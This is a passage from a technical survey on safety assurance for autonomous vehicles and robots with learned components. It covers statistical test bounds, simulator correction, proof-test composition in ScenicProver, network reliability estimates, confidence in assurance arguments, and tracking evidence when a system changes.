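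In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after three had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and it also paused freeway driving in its other markets. The ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

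The 82% reduction is compatible with the ban. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the cars have driven too few miles on them. Even if it included them, entering a closure without hitting anything wouldn't count as a crash, although it could endanger road workers.

A crash record can also contain too little data about a rare situation. If one mile in 10,000 leads past a construction site, 271.3 million miles include only about 27,000 such miles. Even with no injury crashes there, the upper limit at 95% confidence would be about 110 injury crashes per million miles, almost 30 times the human average for all streets. The claim "the car stays out of closed construction zones" therefore needs its own goal in the assurance case, with evidence from tests at construction sites.

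Another limitation is that a developer needs an assurance case before the cars carry passengers, but this record is only available after they do. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a release is ready, and later uses the crash data to check that process.

### Taking earlier evidence into account

The calculation for 275 million miles leaves out everything the developers knew before the first test drive. For example, they may have verified a simple backup controller and so have good reason to expect few failures. Bayesian inference can include such knowledge in the prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that it updates with the test results.

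Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, though, and a mathematically convenient one may contain unfounded optimism. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Zhao and colleagues use, requires only a partial statement: "we are confident to degree $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$". It then considers all the priors that fit this statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give. For $n$ tests without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is at most $p$ is:

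$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The formula reflects the worst case, in which the rate is exactly $\epsilon$, the most the developers' goal allows, if they have met that goal, and barely above $p$ if they haven't. A rate barely above $p$ violates the claim but is the hardest violation to detect.

Suppose the developers of the braking car aimed for at most one failure in 100,000 emergency stops, and they are 80% confident that they succeeded. They want to claim a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. After 1,000 clean tests, the formula gives

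$$C = \frac{0.8 \times 0.990}{0.8 \times 0.990 + 0.2 \times 0.368} \approx 0.915$$

The number of clean tests they need for 95% confidence depends heavily on how confident they were at the start:

| Prior confidence | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4,370 |
| 50% | 2,970 |
| 80% | 1,570 |
| 90% | 750 |

The binomial bound requires about 3,000, whatever the developers believed beforehand. (Unlike the confidence in the binomial bound, the Bayesian figure is the probability that this car's failure rate is at most $p$.)

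For road deaths, Zhao and colleagues assumed that a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. If the company is 90% confident before testing that it has met this goal, it needs 69 million fatality-free miles, instead of 275 million, to show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If it is 10% confident, it needs 476 million.

A developer who can defend the 90% prior confidence needs about 200 million fewer miles of testing. That confidence should be a goal in the assurance case, supported by verification results and the record of similar systems. Even a perfect test record can't support a claim that the failure rate is below $\epsilon$ with this method, because the developers made no statement about lower rates.

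Failures during testing greatly increase the number of miles needed. Under the worst-case assumption, a car that meets its goal is nearly perfect, so a failure strongly suggests that the car doesn't meet it. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with 43 deaths on record, a company with 90% prior confidence would need 79 billion miles to show that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers. The RAND calculation gives 5 billion.

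Developers may also want to use a good record in one place as evidence of safety in another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, and the company is 99% confident that it is at least as safe in a second city. The car then needs another 19 million miles in the second city, but it needs 170 million if the company is only 80% confident, because a car that is excellent in the first city could still be poor in the second.

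*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applied a similar method to a car that drives in the same city in winter and summer. In its example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, although the company was 90% confident that summer was no worse. Additional winter scenarios had less and less effect.

All these results depend on what the test team records. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs that count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, even when they try to use the logs cautiously. For the braking car, a false alarm is braking for no reason, and a missed danger is not braking for an obstacle. Unnecessary braking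 is hard to identify because a safe stop doesn't show that the car had to brake. The team has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, which usually requires a simulation.

### Correcting a simulator with a few physical tests

A team that has run thousands of simulations can use a small number of physical tests to measure how far the simulator is off. It chooses $n$ scenarios at random and runs each of them both in reality and in the simulator. It also simulates $N$ further scenarios from the same distribution. If $Y_i$ is a real result and $f_i$ a simulated one, the estimate of the real average is:

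$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

Prediction-powered inference averages the results of additional simulations and corrects the bias of that average using scenarios run both in simulation and on the track. Suppose the braking car stops an average of 3.0 metres before the obstacle in 1,000 simulations. In 20 scenarios that the team also runs on the track, the real car stops an average of 0.4 metres closer to the obstacle than the simulated one. The corrected estimate is therefore 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6 metres.

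The correction also has to be precise. Suppose the stopping gap varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, both on the track and in the simulator, but the difference between the two varies by only 0.5 metres. The estimate then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{20} + \frac{1.5^2}{1000}} \approx 0.12 \text{ metres}$$

The team would need about 150 physical tests to match that without the simulations. If the difference varied by 1.5 metres or more, the simulations would not help.

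A related method, control variates, multiplies the simulated results by a factor $\beta$, which the team chooses to suit the data. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Even with unlimited simulations, a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the original variance remains. A correlation of 0.9 therefore saves up to 81% of the physical tests, 0.5 saves up to 25%, and 0.1 saves up to 1%. A constant error in the simulator does no harm, because the saving depends on how well the simulator predicts which scenarios go better and which go worse.

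For 138 real intersection scenes, Luo and colleagues compared the car's smallest distance to another vehicle with the result from a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. The correlation was 0.995. Adding 781 simulations made the estimate of the average smallest distance as precise as one from 807 real scenes.

They also tested how accurately a four-legged robot follows speed commands. The correlation was only 0.07, and 400 additional simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. A small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62. But the team had to set aside 50 of its 200 paired tests to train this model, and the final variance was only about 6% lower than with the physical tests alone.

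Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. They evaluated two learned controllers, with 60 paired tests in each experiment:

| Experiment | Correlation | Physical tests saved |
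|---|---|---|
| Controller trained to pick up a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose controller, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Same controller, without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |

The robot, the controller and the simulator were the same in the last two experiments. The simulator correctly predicted that the fourth position was harder than the other three, but not the smaller differences among them. A developer therefore can't describe a simulator as "well correlated with reality" without naming the scenarios where this holds.

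The choice of method also affects how far an assessor can trust the result. Badithela and colleagues point out that control variates rely on a variance estimated from the paired tests. With few paired tests, this estimate can be too low, and the stated interval may then miss the true average more often than it should. Their own intervals remain valid for small samples, but only if all the scenarios come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, so the guarantee also depends on how similar the two collections are.

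Neither experiment concerned rare failures, for which the savings largely disappear. A car can keep an average distance of 10 metres from the nearest vehicle and still collide occasionally. If the team estimates a collision rate instead, it has to allow for collisions that the simulator misses. Suppose the car passes 60 tests on the track and the same 60 in the simulator. At 95% confidence, real collisions that the simulator doesn't show could still occur in up to about 5% of scenarios. More simulations wouldn't lower that limit, because only physical tests can reveal such collisions.

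## How can proof, simulation and tests be combined?

The developers of the braking car might have a proof about the controller, thousands of simulations of the perception system and a few measurements of the brakes. A regulator may want one statement about the whole car, such as that it keeps its distance in at least 99% of cases. To derive that statement, the developers need rules for combining these different kinds of results.

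ScenicProver, the tool from Vin and colleagues, reports every result as a probability $p$ and a confidence $c$. The probability is a lower bound on how often a contract holds in randomly drawn runs. The confidence is the minimum share of repeated analyses in which that bound would be correct.

| Evidence | $p$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that the proof assistant Lean accepts | 1 | 1 |
| Simulation runs | Binomial lower bound | The user's choice |
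| An assumption | The user's figure | The user's figure |

If Lean rejects a proof, $p$ is 0, so the failed proof adds nothing. The tool fixes the number of simulations in advance, so users can't stop as soon as the results happen to look good.

### Rules for combining results

Suppose the perception contract holds in at least 95% of runs and the braking contract in at least 99%. In the worst case, the two never fail in the same run, so 5% + 1% = 6% of runs contain a failure. ScenicProver therefore uses this rule when it composes two contracts:

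$$p = p_1 + p_2 - 1, \qquad c = c_1c_2$$

The rule for $p$ is valid however the failures are related. If rain causes both kinds of failure, they overlap and the car does better than the bound. But the bound gets weaker with every uncertain part, so twenty contracts at 99% each guarantee only 80% together.

Vin and colleagues also introduce an operation called weak merge, which lets developers cover some conditions with a proof and the rest with tests. If the proof's conditions hold in a share $a$ of the scenarios, the bound is a weighted average:

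$$p = a\,p_1 + (1-a)\,p_2$$

For example, if a proof covers 40% of the scenarios and tests give a bound of 95% for the others, the combined bound is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 97%. The merge is "weak" because the new contract ensures only that at least one of the two original guarantees holds, which makes no difference if the guarantees are the same.

The tool draws scenarios at random. If the proof covers a scenario, the tool counts it as a pass without simulating it. It simulates the rest and calculates a binomial bound from all the results. This works only if the tool can tell from the starting scene whether the proof applies. If it could start raining halfway through a run, a proof for dry weather wouldn't justify skipping the simulation.

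### The braking car from top to bottom

The top-level contract in the braking study is that the car always stays more than 5 metres from the vehicle ahead. It applies to a car that starts from rest, stays in its lane and never exceeds 5.4 m/s, or about 19 km/h. ScenicProver prints the argument for it as a tree. These are the claims directly below the top:

| Claim | Evidence | $p$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
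| The estimated distance is within 0.1 metres of the true one. | Proof, assumptions and simulation | 95.59% | 99.9% |
| The speedometer is exact. | Assumption | 100% | 100% |
| The controller orders full braking when the estimated distance is too short. | Proof | 100% | 100% |
| Full braking reduces the speed by a set amount at each step. | Assumption | 99% | 99.9% |

Another Lean proof shows that the four claims together imply the top-level contract. The result for the car is therefore 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 94.59%, at a confidence of 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8%.

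The figure for the estimated distance comes from a weak merge. The guarantees assumed for the radar and laser both hold if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide and there is no rain or snow, which is true in about 35% of the scenarios. A proof about the median filter shows that the estimate is accurate when both guarantees hold.

In eight hours, the tool counted 1,876 scenarios as passes because of this proof. It completed 3,643 simulations under the other conditions, and the estimate was inaccurate in 197 of them. The total was therefore 5,322 passes out of 5,519 scenarios, which gives the bound of 95.59%.

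For comparison, the team spent another eight hours simulating scenarios of every kind, without using the sensor guarantees. The estimate was inaccurate in 220 of 3,594 runs, which gave a bound of 92.55% for perception and 91.55% for the car. The analysis with weak merge did better within 15 minutes.

The comparison shows how much the sensor guarantees help, but not whether they improve on testing the whole car. Both analyses tested whether the estimated distance was accurate, not whether the car kept its distance. Many inaccurate estimates are harmless, so testing the top-level contract directly might have given a higher figure than either analysis did.

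The published counts also seem to contradict each other. If the sensor guarantees hold, every inaccurate estimate occurs outside the guaranteed conditions. The baseline's overall failure rate of 6.1% would then imply a rate of about 9% outside those conditions, but the weak-merge analysis measured only 5.4% there. The 6.1% and 5.4% rates are consistent only if the estimate also fails in about 7% of the scenarios that the proof is supposed to cover.

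Chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because the baseline data give an upper limit of about 95% on how often the estimate is accurate, while the weak-merge analysis gives a lower limit of 95.59%. The simulated sensors may not always meet their guarantees, or the two analyses may have differed in some other way. An assessor shouldn't rely on the 94.59% until somebody has found the cause.

Even if the 94.59% figure is correct, the car could still come too close in about one run out of 18. More simulations could raise the figure, but the assumption about the brakes limits it to 99%. Replacing an assumption with better evidence may be the quickest way to improve a result like this.

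### A drone beside a wall

The other case study is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor but move closer to them when it is too far away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors.

Vin and colleagues assume that both estimates are accurate to 0.3 metres if satellite reception is good and the horizontal wind is at most 6 m/s. They also assume that the drone follows its commands closely enough if the crosswind and vertical wind stay below certain limits. All these conditions hold in 53% of the scenarios, and for these scenarios Lean proofs show that the drone meets its contract. The tool simulated only the other 47%.

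| Analysis (8 hours) | Simulations | Failures | Scenarios covered by proof | Lower bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Weak merge | 1,738 | 0 | 1,980 | 99.81% |

This comparison is fairer than the one for the car, because the baseline tested the whole drone against its actual contract. The possible failure rate fell from 0.39% to 0.19%. Simulation alone would have needed about 17 hours to reach 0.19%. About 930 of the baseline runs must have been in the guaranteed conditions, and none failed, so the data are at least compatible with the assumptions.

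Writing the car's proofs by hand took a long time. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. These proofs are no less trustworthy, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks the proofs. But someone still has to check that the contracts describe what the drone should do.

### What the bounds leave out

Multiplying the confidences assumes that an error in one result doesn't make an error in another more likely. Without this assumption, developers can use $c_1 + c_2 - 1$ instead of $c_1c_2$. For two results at 99.9%, both formulas give 99.8%, so the assumption hardly matters for the car. It matters more for long arguments at lower confidence. Ten results at 95% give 60% by multiplication but only 50% by the safer formula.

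Mistakes that the calculated confidence doesn't cover are a bigger problem. In the braking study, the simulated camera's errors don't depend on how hard the car brakes. If braking tilts the real camera, running more of these simulations wouldn't reveal it, and the calculated confidence would still be 99.8%.

The bounds also apply only to the simulator. Developers could use the composition rule to extend them to the real car, but this would be expensive. If they ran 60 scenarios both on the track and in simulation and found no failures that the simulator missed, such failures could still occur in up to about 5% of scenarios. The bound for the real car would then be 0.9459 + 0.951 − 1 = 89.7%, at about 95% confidence. Developers would need many more track tests before the simulator stopped being the weakest part of the argument.

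### Estimating the reliability of a network

ScenicProver currently treats a network as a black box and only tests it. Another approach uses a network's robustness results to estimate how often it will be wrong in use.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) explain the idea in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* using a network whose input is a single number. A verifier finds a range around each training example within which the network's answer doesn't change. If the network is right at each example, and the correct answer doesn't change within the range either, the network is right throughout these ranges. If the ranges cover 98% of all inputs and every input is equally likely, the failure rate is at most 2%.

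The verifier may be faulty, though, and some neighbours may have a different correct answer. The assessors therefore state their confidence in the 2%, for example 90%. Zhao and colleagues use this statement as the starting point for conservative Bayesian inference and update it with operational data. They leave open how to justify the 90%.

For pictures, small ranges around the training examples cover almost none of the possible inputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, therefore estimate error rates instead of requiring proofs. They divide the inputs into small cells and add up the error rates, weighted by how often each cell occurs in use:

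$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $\lambda$ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, $\lambda_i$ is its error rate within cell $i$, and $\text{Op}_i$ is the probability that an input falls into that cell. Suppose there were only three cells: daylight (90% of pictures, 0.1% errors), rain (9%, 1% errors) and low sun (1%, 30% errors). Then $\lambda$ would be 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.3% = 0.48%, with most of the errors occurring in low sun, the rarest condition.

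The real cells are much smaller. Dong and colleagues choose them so that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate the operational profile from recorded data, then draw random inputs from each cell and count the network's errors. They tested this on artificial data, where each input is a point in a square:

| Data set | Error on test points | Estimated $\lambda$ |
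|---|---|---|
| Main example, 62,500 cells | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data, 62,500 cells | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data, 250,000 cells | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the robustness of these networks. But they also assume that the data represent actual use, which would make the error on the test points a direct estimate of $\lambda$. The method's estimate is lower than this direct estimate in all three cases, and almost ten times lower for the sparse data.

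One possible cause is how the method labels cells that contain no data. It gives each one the label the network chooses most often there, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell counts as always right. An assessor most needs to know about regions where the network performs very badly, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the network's usual label is correct is a strong assumption if such regions exist.

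The upper limits in the results also need checking. For the main example, the table gives a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, but the stated formula gives about 0.9% with that variance. The published limit is correct only if the variance column contains standard deviations.

The space of possible camera pictures has too many cells to examine them all. For a simulated underwater vehicle, the team compressed each picture to eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those numbers, and tested the network on slightly altered versions of randomly sampled pictures. The estimate therefore depends on how well the eight numbers describe what the vehicle will encounter.

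The team also applied the method to a physical robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training the robot's neural network on deliberately disturbed pictures made it more robust but reduced its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can cancel the benefit, so developers shouldn't use robustness as their only measure of reliability.

To connect $\lambda$ to the whole machine's safety, Dong and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident. For instance, a misclassified object can give the route planner a wrong value, bringing the vehicle too close to a pipeline. Developers start with a tolerable accident rate and work backwards to find the error rate allowed for the network. For the underwater vehicle, the team suggests using the record of human divers as the target, but finds there may not be enough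 data on it.

### The probability that a component is perfect

Some safety requirements are too strict to demonstrate by testing. Aircraft makers, for example, have to show that certain catastrophic failures occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) cites a calculation that a suitable test campaign could take 114,000 years. Proofs don't produce failure rates, so Rushby looks for a way to derive a probability from a proof.

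His answer builds on an idea from Bev Littlewood, a reliability researcher. Instead of asking how often a program fails, an assessor asks how likely it is to be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. Perfect software never fails, and in the worst case imperfect software always does, so:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \Pr(\text{imperfect})$$

A proof can make perfection more likely but not certain, because the requirement may be wrong. Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

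The idea is most useful for a system with a complex main part and a simple backup, either of which can prevent an accident. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, took it from the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

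Developers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two such systems, because both may fail in the same difficult emergencies. However, developers can multiply the main system's failure rate $p_A$ by the probability $p_B$ that the backup is imperfect:

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

This works because the backup is either perfect or has a fault, regardless of how difficult a particular emergency is. If the two probabilities are known, a failure of the main system therefore doesn't change the probability that the backup has a fault.

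In practice, assessors don't know the two probabilities, and one mistake could make them wrong about both systems. For example, both development teams may have worked from the same wrong requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for such common causes and suggest a cautious value of one in 100,000. With $p_A$ = 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Probability that the backup is imperfect | Upper bound on failures per 100,000 emergencies |
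|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 1.01 |

Better proofs reduce risk a lot at first, but the common causes soon account for almost all the risk that remains. This seriously limits how much proofs can help the braking car if its learned controller and its verified backup use the same camera. If the camera misses one obstacle in 1,000, that alone adds 100 failures per 100,000 emergencies, and no proof about the backup's software reduces them.

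The bound covers only failures to act. Littlewood and Rushby analyse unnecessary interventions by the backup separately.

The argument for perfection suits a small backup controller with a simple specification, but it is a poor fit for a large camera network, which everybody expects to make mistakes. In ScenicProver, a developer would record doubt about such a controller in the confidence $c$. A developer who is 99% sure that the proof covers the right requirement could enter $p$ = 100% and $c$ = 99%. The confidence for the braking car would then fall from 99.8% to 98.8%.

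### Sound reasoning before numbers

That 98.8% would combine numbers from thousands of simulations with numbers based on one person's opinion. Researchers disagree about whether such calculations are useful.

In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway published a critique of a dozen methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases. They modified the developers' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. They also objected that the developers had mostly shown an example with a plausible answer instead of testing whether the method led to better decisions.

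Averaging confidence scores can hide a claim that has no evidence. Suppose an assurance case has ten claims. Nine have strong evidence and score 100%, while the claim that the brakes work has no evidence and scores 0%. The average is 90%, although nobody should drive a car without evidence that its brakes work. Multiplying the scores avoids this mistake because the result is 0%, but no formula can account for a claim that is missing from the case.

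Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, deal with part of this objection by putting the reasoning first. The authors of a case should build an argument in which the lower claims logically imply the higher ones, with as few exceptions as possible. Then they should search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself. An example is a track test in which the car hit the obstacle.
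- An undercutting defeater attacks the link between the evidence and the claim. An example is that all the test cars had new brake pads.

The people writing an assurance case can respond to a defeater with new evidence, a design change or a narrower claim. They record the defeater and the response so that a reviewer can judge both. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes another defence against wishful thinking: building a counter-case that argues against the claim.

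Authors can then use a confirmation measure to estimate numerically how strongly evidence supports a claim, for example by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose a car passes 20 braking tests. The probability of this result is 98% if the car fails once in 1,000 stops and 82% if it fails once in 100, so the tests hardly distinguish a good car from a much worse one. Authors list any remaining defeaters as residual doubts, which somebody has to accept explicitly.

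A simpler measure counts resolved defeaters, so an assurance case with eight of its ten defeaters resolved scores "8|10". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this count doesn't show how much each resolved defeater should increase confidence. A remaining defeater could be as minor as a spelling mistake in a report or as serious as a camera that doesn't work at night.

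In support of calculation, Zhao, Banks and their colleagues argue that claims about learned components are naturally probabilistic, because these components will sometimes be wrong. They add that everyone who approves a system on the basis of a safety case judges how far to trust it, with or without a number, and writing the judgement down at least lets others challenge it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied Assurance 2.0 to highly capable AI models, reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can calculate a reliable absolute confidence for a whole case. It says comparisons can still be useful, such as whether one version of a case is stronger than another, but leaves open whether they justify the effort.

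The calculation for the braking car is also easier to defend when used for comparison. It shows that the brake assumption keeps the result below 99%, and a developer can act on that even if the exact total is wrong. To inform a decision about putting the car on the road, the developers should show the simulated figures separately from the personal estimates, as ScenicProver's printed argument does by marking each assumption.

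### When methods disagree

Two lower bounds can differ without contradicting each other. "At least 91%" and "at least 94%" are both true of a car that succeeds 96% of the time. Two methods conflict if one rules out what the other has observed, such as a crash that was proved impossible.

Farrell and colleagues describe how Webster and colleagues used formal verification, simulation and experiments on a physical robot to analyse a handover task. The robot hands a table leg to a person, and should let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are right. The researchers used the results of each method to improve the models or requirements of the others, and repeated the process when the results didn't match.

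Suppose a model checker proves that the robot never lets go while the grip is weak, but in an experiment the leg falls to the floor. There are several possible explanations:

| What is wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The modelled pressure sensor is exact, but the real one is noisy. | Add the noise and repeat the proof. |
| The requirement | It demands a firm grip when the robot decides to let go, but the person loosens it before the robot's hand opens. | Demand a firm grip until the hand is open. |
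| The test | The person wore thick gloves, which the conditions of use exclude. | Repeat the test with bare hands. |

When a system fails a test despite a proof that its model meets the requirement, the team can narrow down the cause by replaying the recorded experiment in the model. If the model allows the same sequence of events, the requirement is probably too weak, because the proof covers everything the model allows, though the verifier could also be faulty. If the model doesn't allow it, either the model is wrong or the test broke one of the model's assumptions.

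The developers could quickly investigate the conflicting counts for the braking car. Each simulation took about eight seconds, so they could run 100 of the scenarios that the proof covers in under 15 minutes. If the estimate fails in 7% of them, at least one failure would almost certainly appear. The developers could then check the log to see whether the radar or the laser sensor had broken its guarantee. For Dong and colleagues' method, people could label some of the empty cells by hand and compare their labels with the network's.

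The developers should record the conflict as a defeater of the claim until they find its cause. They shouldn't average the two results, because at least one is wrong and the average doesn't correspond to any car. If they change the model to match a failed test, they need new tests to check it, since the changed model is guaranteed to agree with the old one.

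## What happens to the argument when the system changes?

Suppose the developers of the braking car retrain its camera network on additional pictures with a low sun. The car now contains a different network from the one they tested. The old results are still correct, but some of them describe a car that the company no longer sells:

| Result | What it depends on | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
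| Proof that the controller orders full braking below the threshold | Controller code | Survives |
| Proof that the median filter is accurate if two sensors are | Filter code | Survives |
| Proof that small changes to a picture don't alter the network's answer | The network's weights | Lapses |
| Track tests in which the camera's error was at most 2 metres | The network, the lens and the test conditions | Lapses |
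| Average deceleration of 8.9 m/s² on the track | Brakes, tyres and road | Survives |
| 9,990 passes in 10,000 simulated runs | All the car's software | Lapses |

Replacing the network can make part of a track run's results out of date. The run in which the car stopped 3.8 metres short no longer counts as a pass, because the new network might have reported a different distance. The brake measurement from that run remains valid, because the network doesn't affect how strongly the brakes work.

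Contracts limit how far the change spreads. The rest of the argument relies on the camera's contract, which allows an error of up to 2 metres while the car is level. If new tests support the same contract, the developers can keep the 29-metre threshold and every proof that uses it. If the new network can be wrong by 3 metres, the developers have to raise the threshold to 30 metres and check each claim that uses the old value.

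The braking study by Vin and colleagues gives an idea of how much work this could save. About a third of its scenarios counted as passes because of the proof about the radar and the laser sensor, which holds whatever the camera reports. With a real camera network, retraining would require new simulations only for the other two thirds. If these led to a bound of 97% for perception, the bound for the car would be 0.97 + 0.99 − 1 = 96%, without any new proofs. (Somebody would first have to explain the conflicting counts in that study.)

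A contract protects the argument only if it covers everything the other parts rely on. Suppose the new network is larger and takes 0.1 seconds longer to process a picture. At 20 m/s, the car travels another 2 metres before it brakes, so the threshold should be 31 metres. If the camera's contract covers accuracy but not delay, the new network meets the contract and the car can still hit the obstacle.

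### A record of what each result examined

To sort results in this way, developers need a record of each result. It should identify the exact versions of the network, code, model and data; the tool and its settings; the assumptions; and the claims that rely on the result.

*Assay* (2026), which deals with AI-assisted software development, gives a precise rule for deciding when a claim is out of date. The rule uses hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. In simplified form, a claim $c$ is fresh if

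$$\beta(s) = h(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in S_c$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of software parts that the claim is about, $\beta(s)$ is the hash of part $s$ when the tool produced the evidence, and $h(s)$ is its current hash. If the two hashes differ for any part, the claim is stale. The method also keeps failed checks, so nobody can repeat a test until it passes and show only the last attempt.

After the retraining, the hash of the network file no longer matches, so the claim about the camera's error becomes stale, while the claim about the controller stays fresh. But the rule can also mark a claim stale when it still holds. With a simple hash of the whole file, correcting a spelling mistake in a comment makes the controller proof stale. The rule can also miss physical wear, because parts such as brake pads have no hash, and a claim about them stays fresh however worn they are.

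### The Evidential Tool Bus

The Evidential Tool Bus, from the American research institute SRI International, keeps such a record while it runs the tools. *HACMS Ground Team Integration* (Rushby, 2012) mentions an aircraft maker that may need to revisit a modified design in 50 years.

A developer sends the bus a query with a blank, such as `camera_test(network_7, pictures_3, Error?)` for the braking car. A server that has the right program runs the test, fills in the blank, and adds the completed claim, such as `camera_test(network_7, pictures_3, 1.8)`, to a table. The bus identifies files by name and hash, so the claim refers to one exact network. If retraining produces `network_8`, the table contains no claim about it, and the developers have to run the test again.

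Developers connect each tool through a wrapper, typically a dozen lines of code. They also write rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, under which a larger claim holds if certain smaller ones do. The bus uses the rules to build a tree from each larger claim down to the tool results.

*Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) reports that the original implementation of the Evidential Tool Bus has not been updated since 2016, but that Beyene and Ruess continued the work and connected it to Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically. Shankar's *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus* describes a second version that also authenticates claims, so that a reader can check who made them.

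Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, applied the bus to a car that parks itself. An object detector is its learned component, and the main requirement is that the car doesn't collide with pedestrians unless it is standing still. Under the top rule, the parking system is safe if three things hold:

- The requirements are valid, and a formal version of them exists.
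- The object detector, the planner and the control component are safe.
- The complete system has gone through scenario tests, security monitoring and runtime monitoring.

When an input changes, the bus identifies the goals it affects. In the published example, a requirement changes. The bus always reruns the goals that use the requirements directly, such as the one that turns them into formal specifications. It reruns indirectly affected goals, such as the one about the planner, only if those first reruns produce different results. If the reworded requirement leads to the same formal specification, the planner's evidence stays valid.

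Sorokin and colleagues give retraining as a reason for using the bus but don't work through an example. Under their rules, a new detector would affect the goals about perception and the complete system. It wouldn't affect the goals about planning and control, because the detector isn't one of their inputs.

That conclusion can be wrong if the rules leave out a dependency. *Resolute* (2014), which presents a similar language, points out that the bus is not connected to a model of the system's architecture. The bus therefore accounts for a dependency only if somebody has written it into a rule. For example, if the new detector is slower and no rule for the control component includes delay, the bus leaves the claim about control unchanged.

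### Data, networks and arguments in one model

Vanderbilt University built a broader set of tools, the ALC Toolchain, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. The project received $7.4 million and ran from April 2018 to April 2022, according to Vanderbilt's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*.

Engineers use a web-based model to draw the system's components, set up experiments, train networks and build GSN diagrams. As Hartsell and colleagues explain, the toolchain stores every change to this model with a hash, so engineers can return to any earlier state. It keeps large files, such as simulation data and trained networks, on a separate server, and the model records how to retrieve them.

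*Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describes a toolchain that records the settings, networks and data for each run. A GSN solution can link to the test data or verification result that supports a claim. An engineer can then trace the claim to its test data, the network that produced them and the data that trained that network. If the car now contains a different network, the claim needs new evidence.

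The main example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe on the seabed. Its complete safety case has about 100 blocks. In *CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components*, Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019) trained the vehicle's network on data from 24 simulated experiments: six pipe shapes, each in its original and mirrored form, with and without disturbances to the vehicle's path. All the training runs used a flat seabed and a pipe of the same size and colour. A reviewer with a record of these conditions can see that a claim about pipes of other colours has no support.

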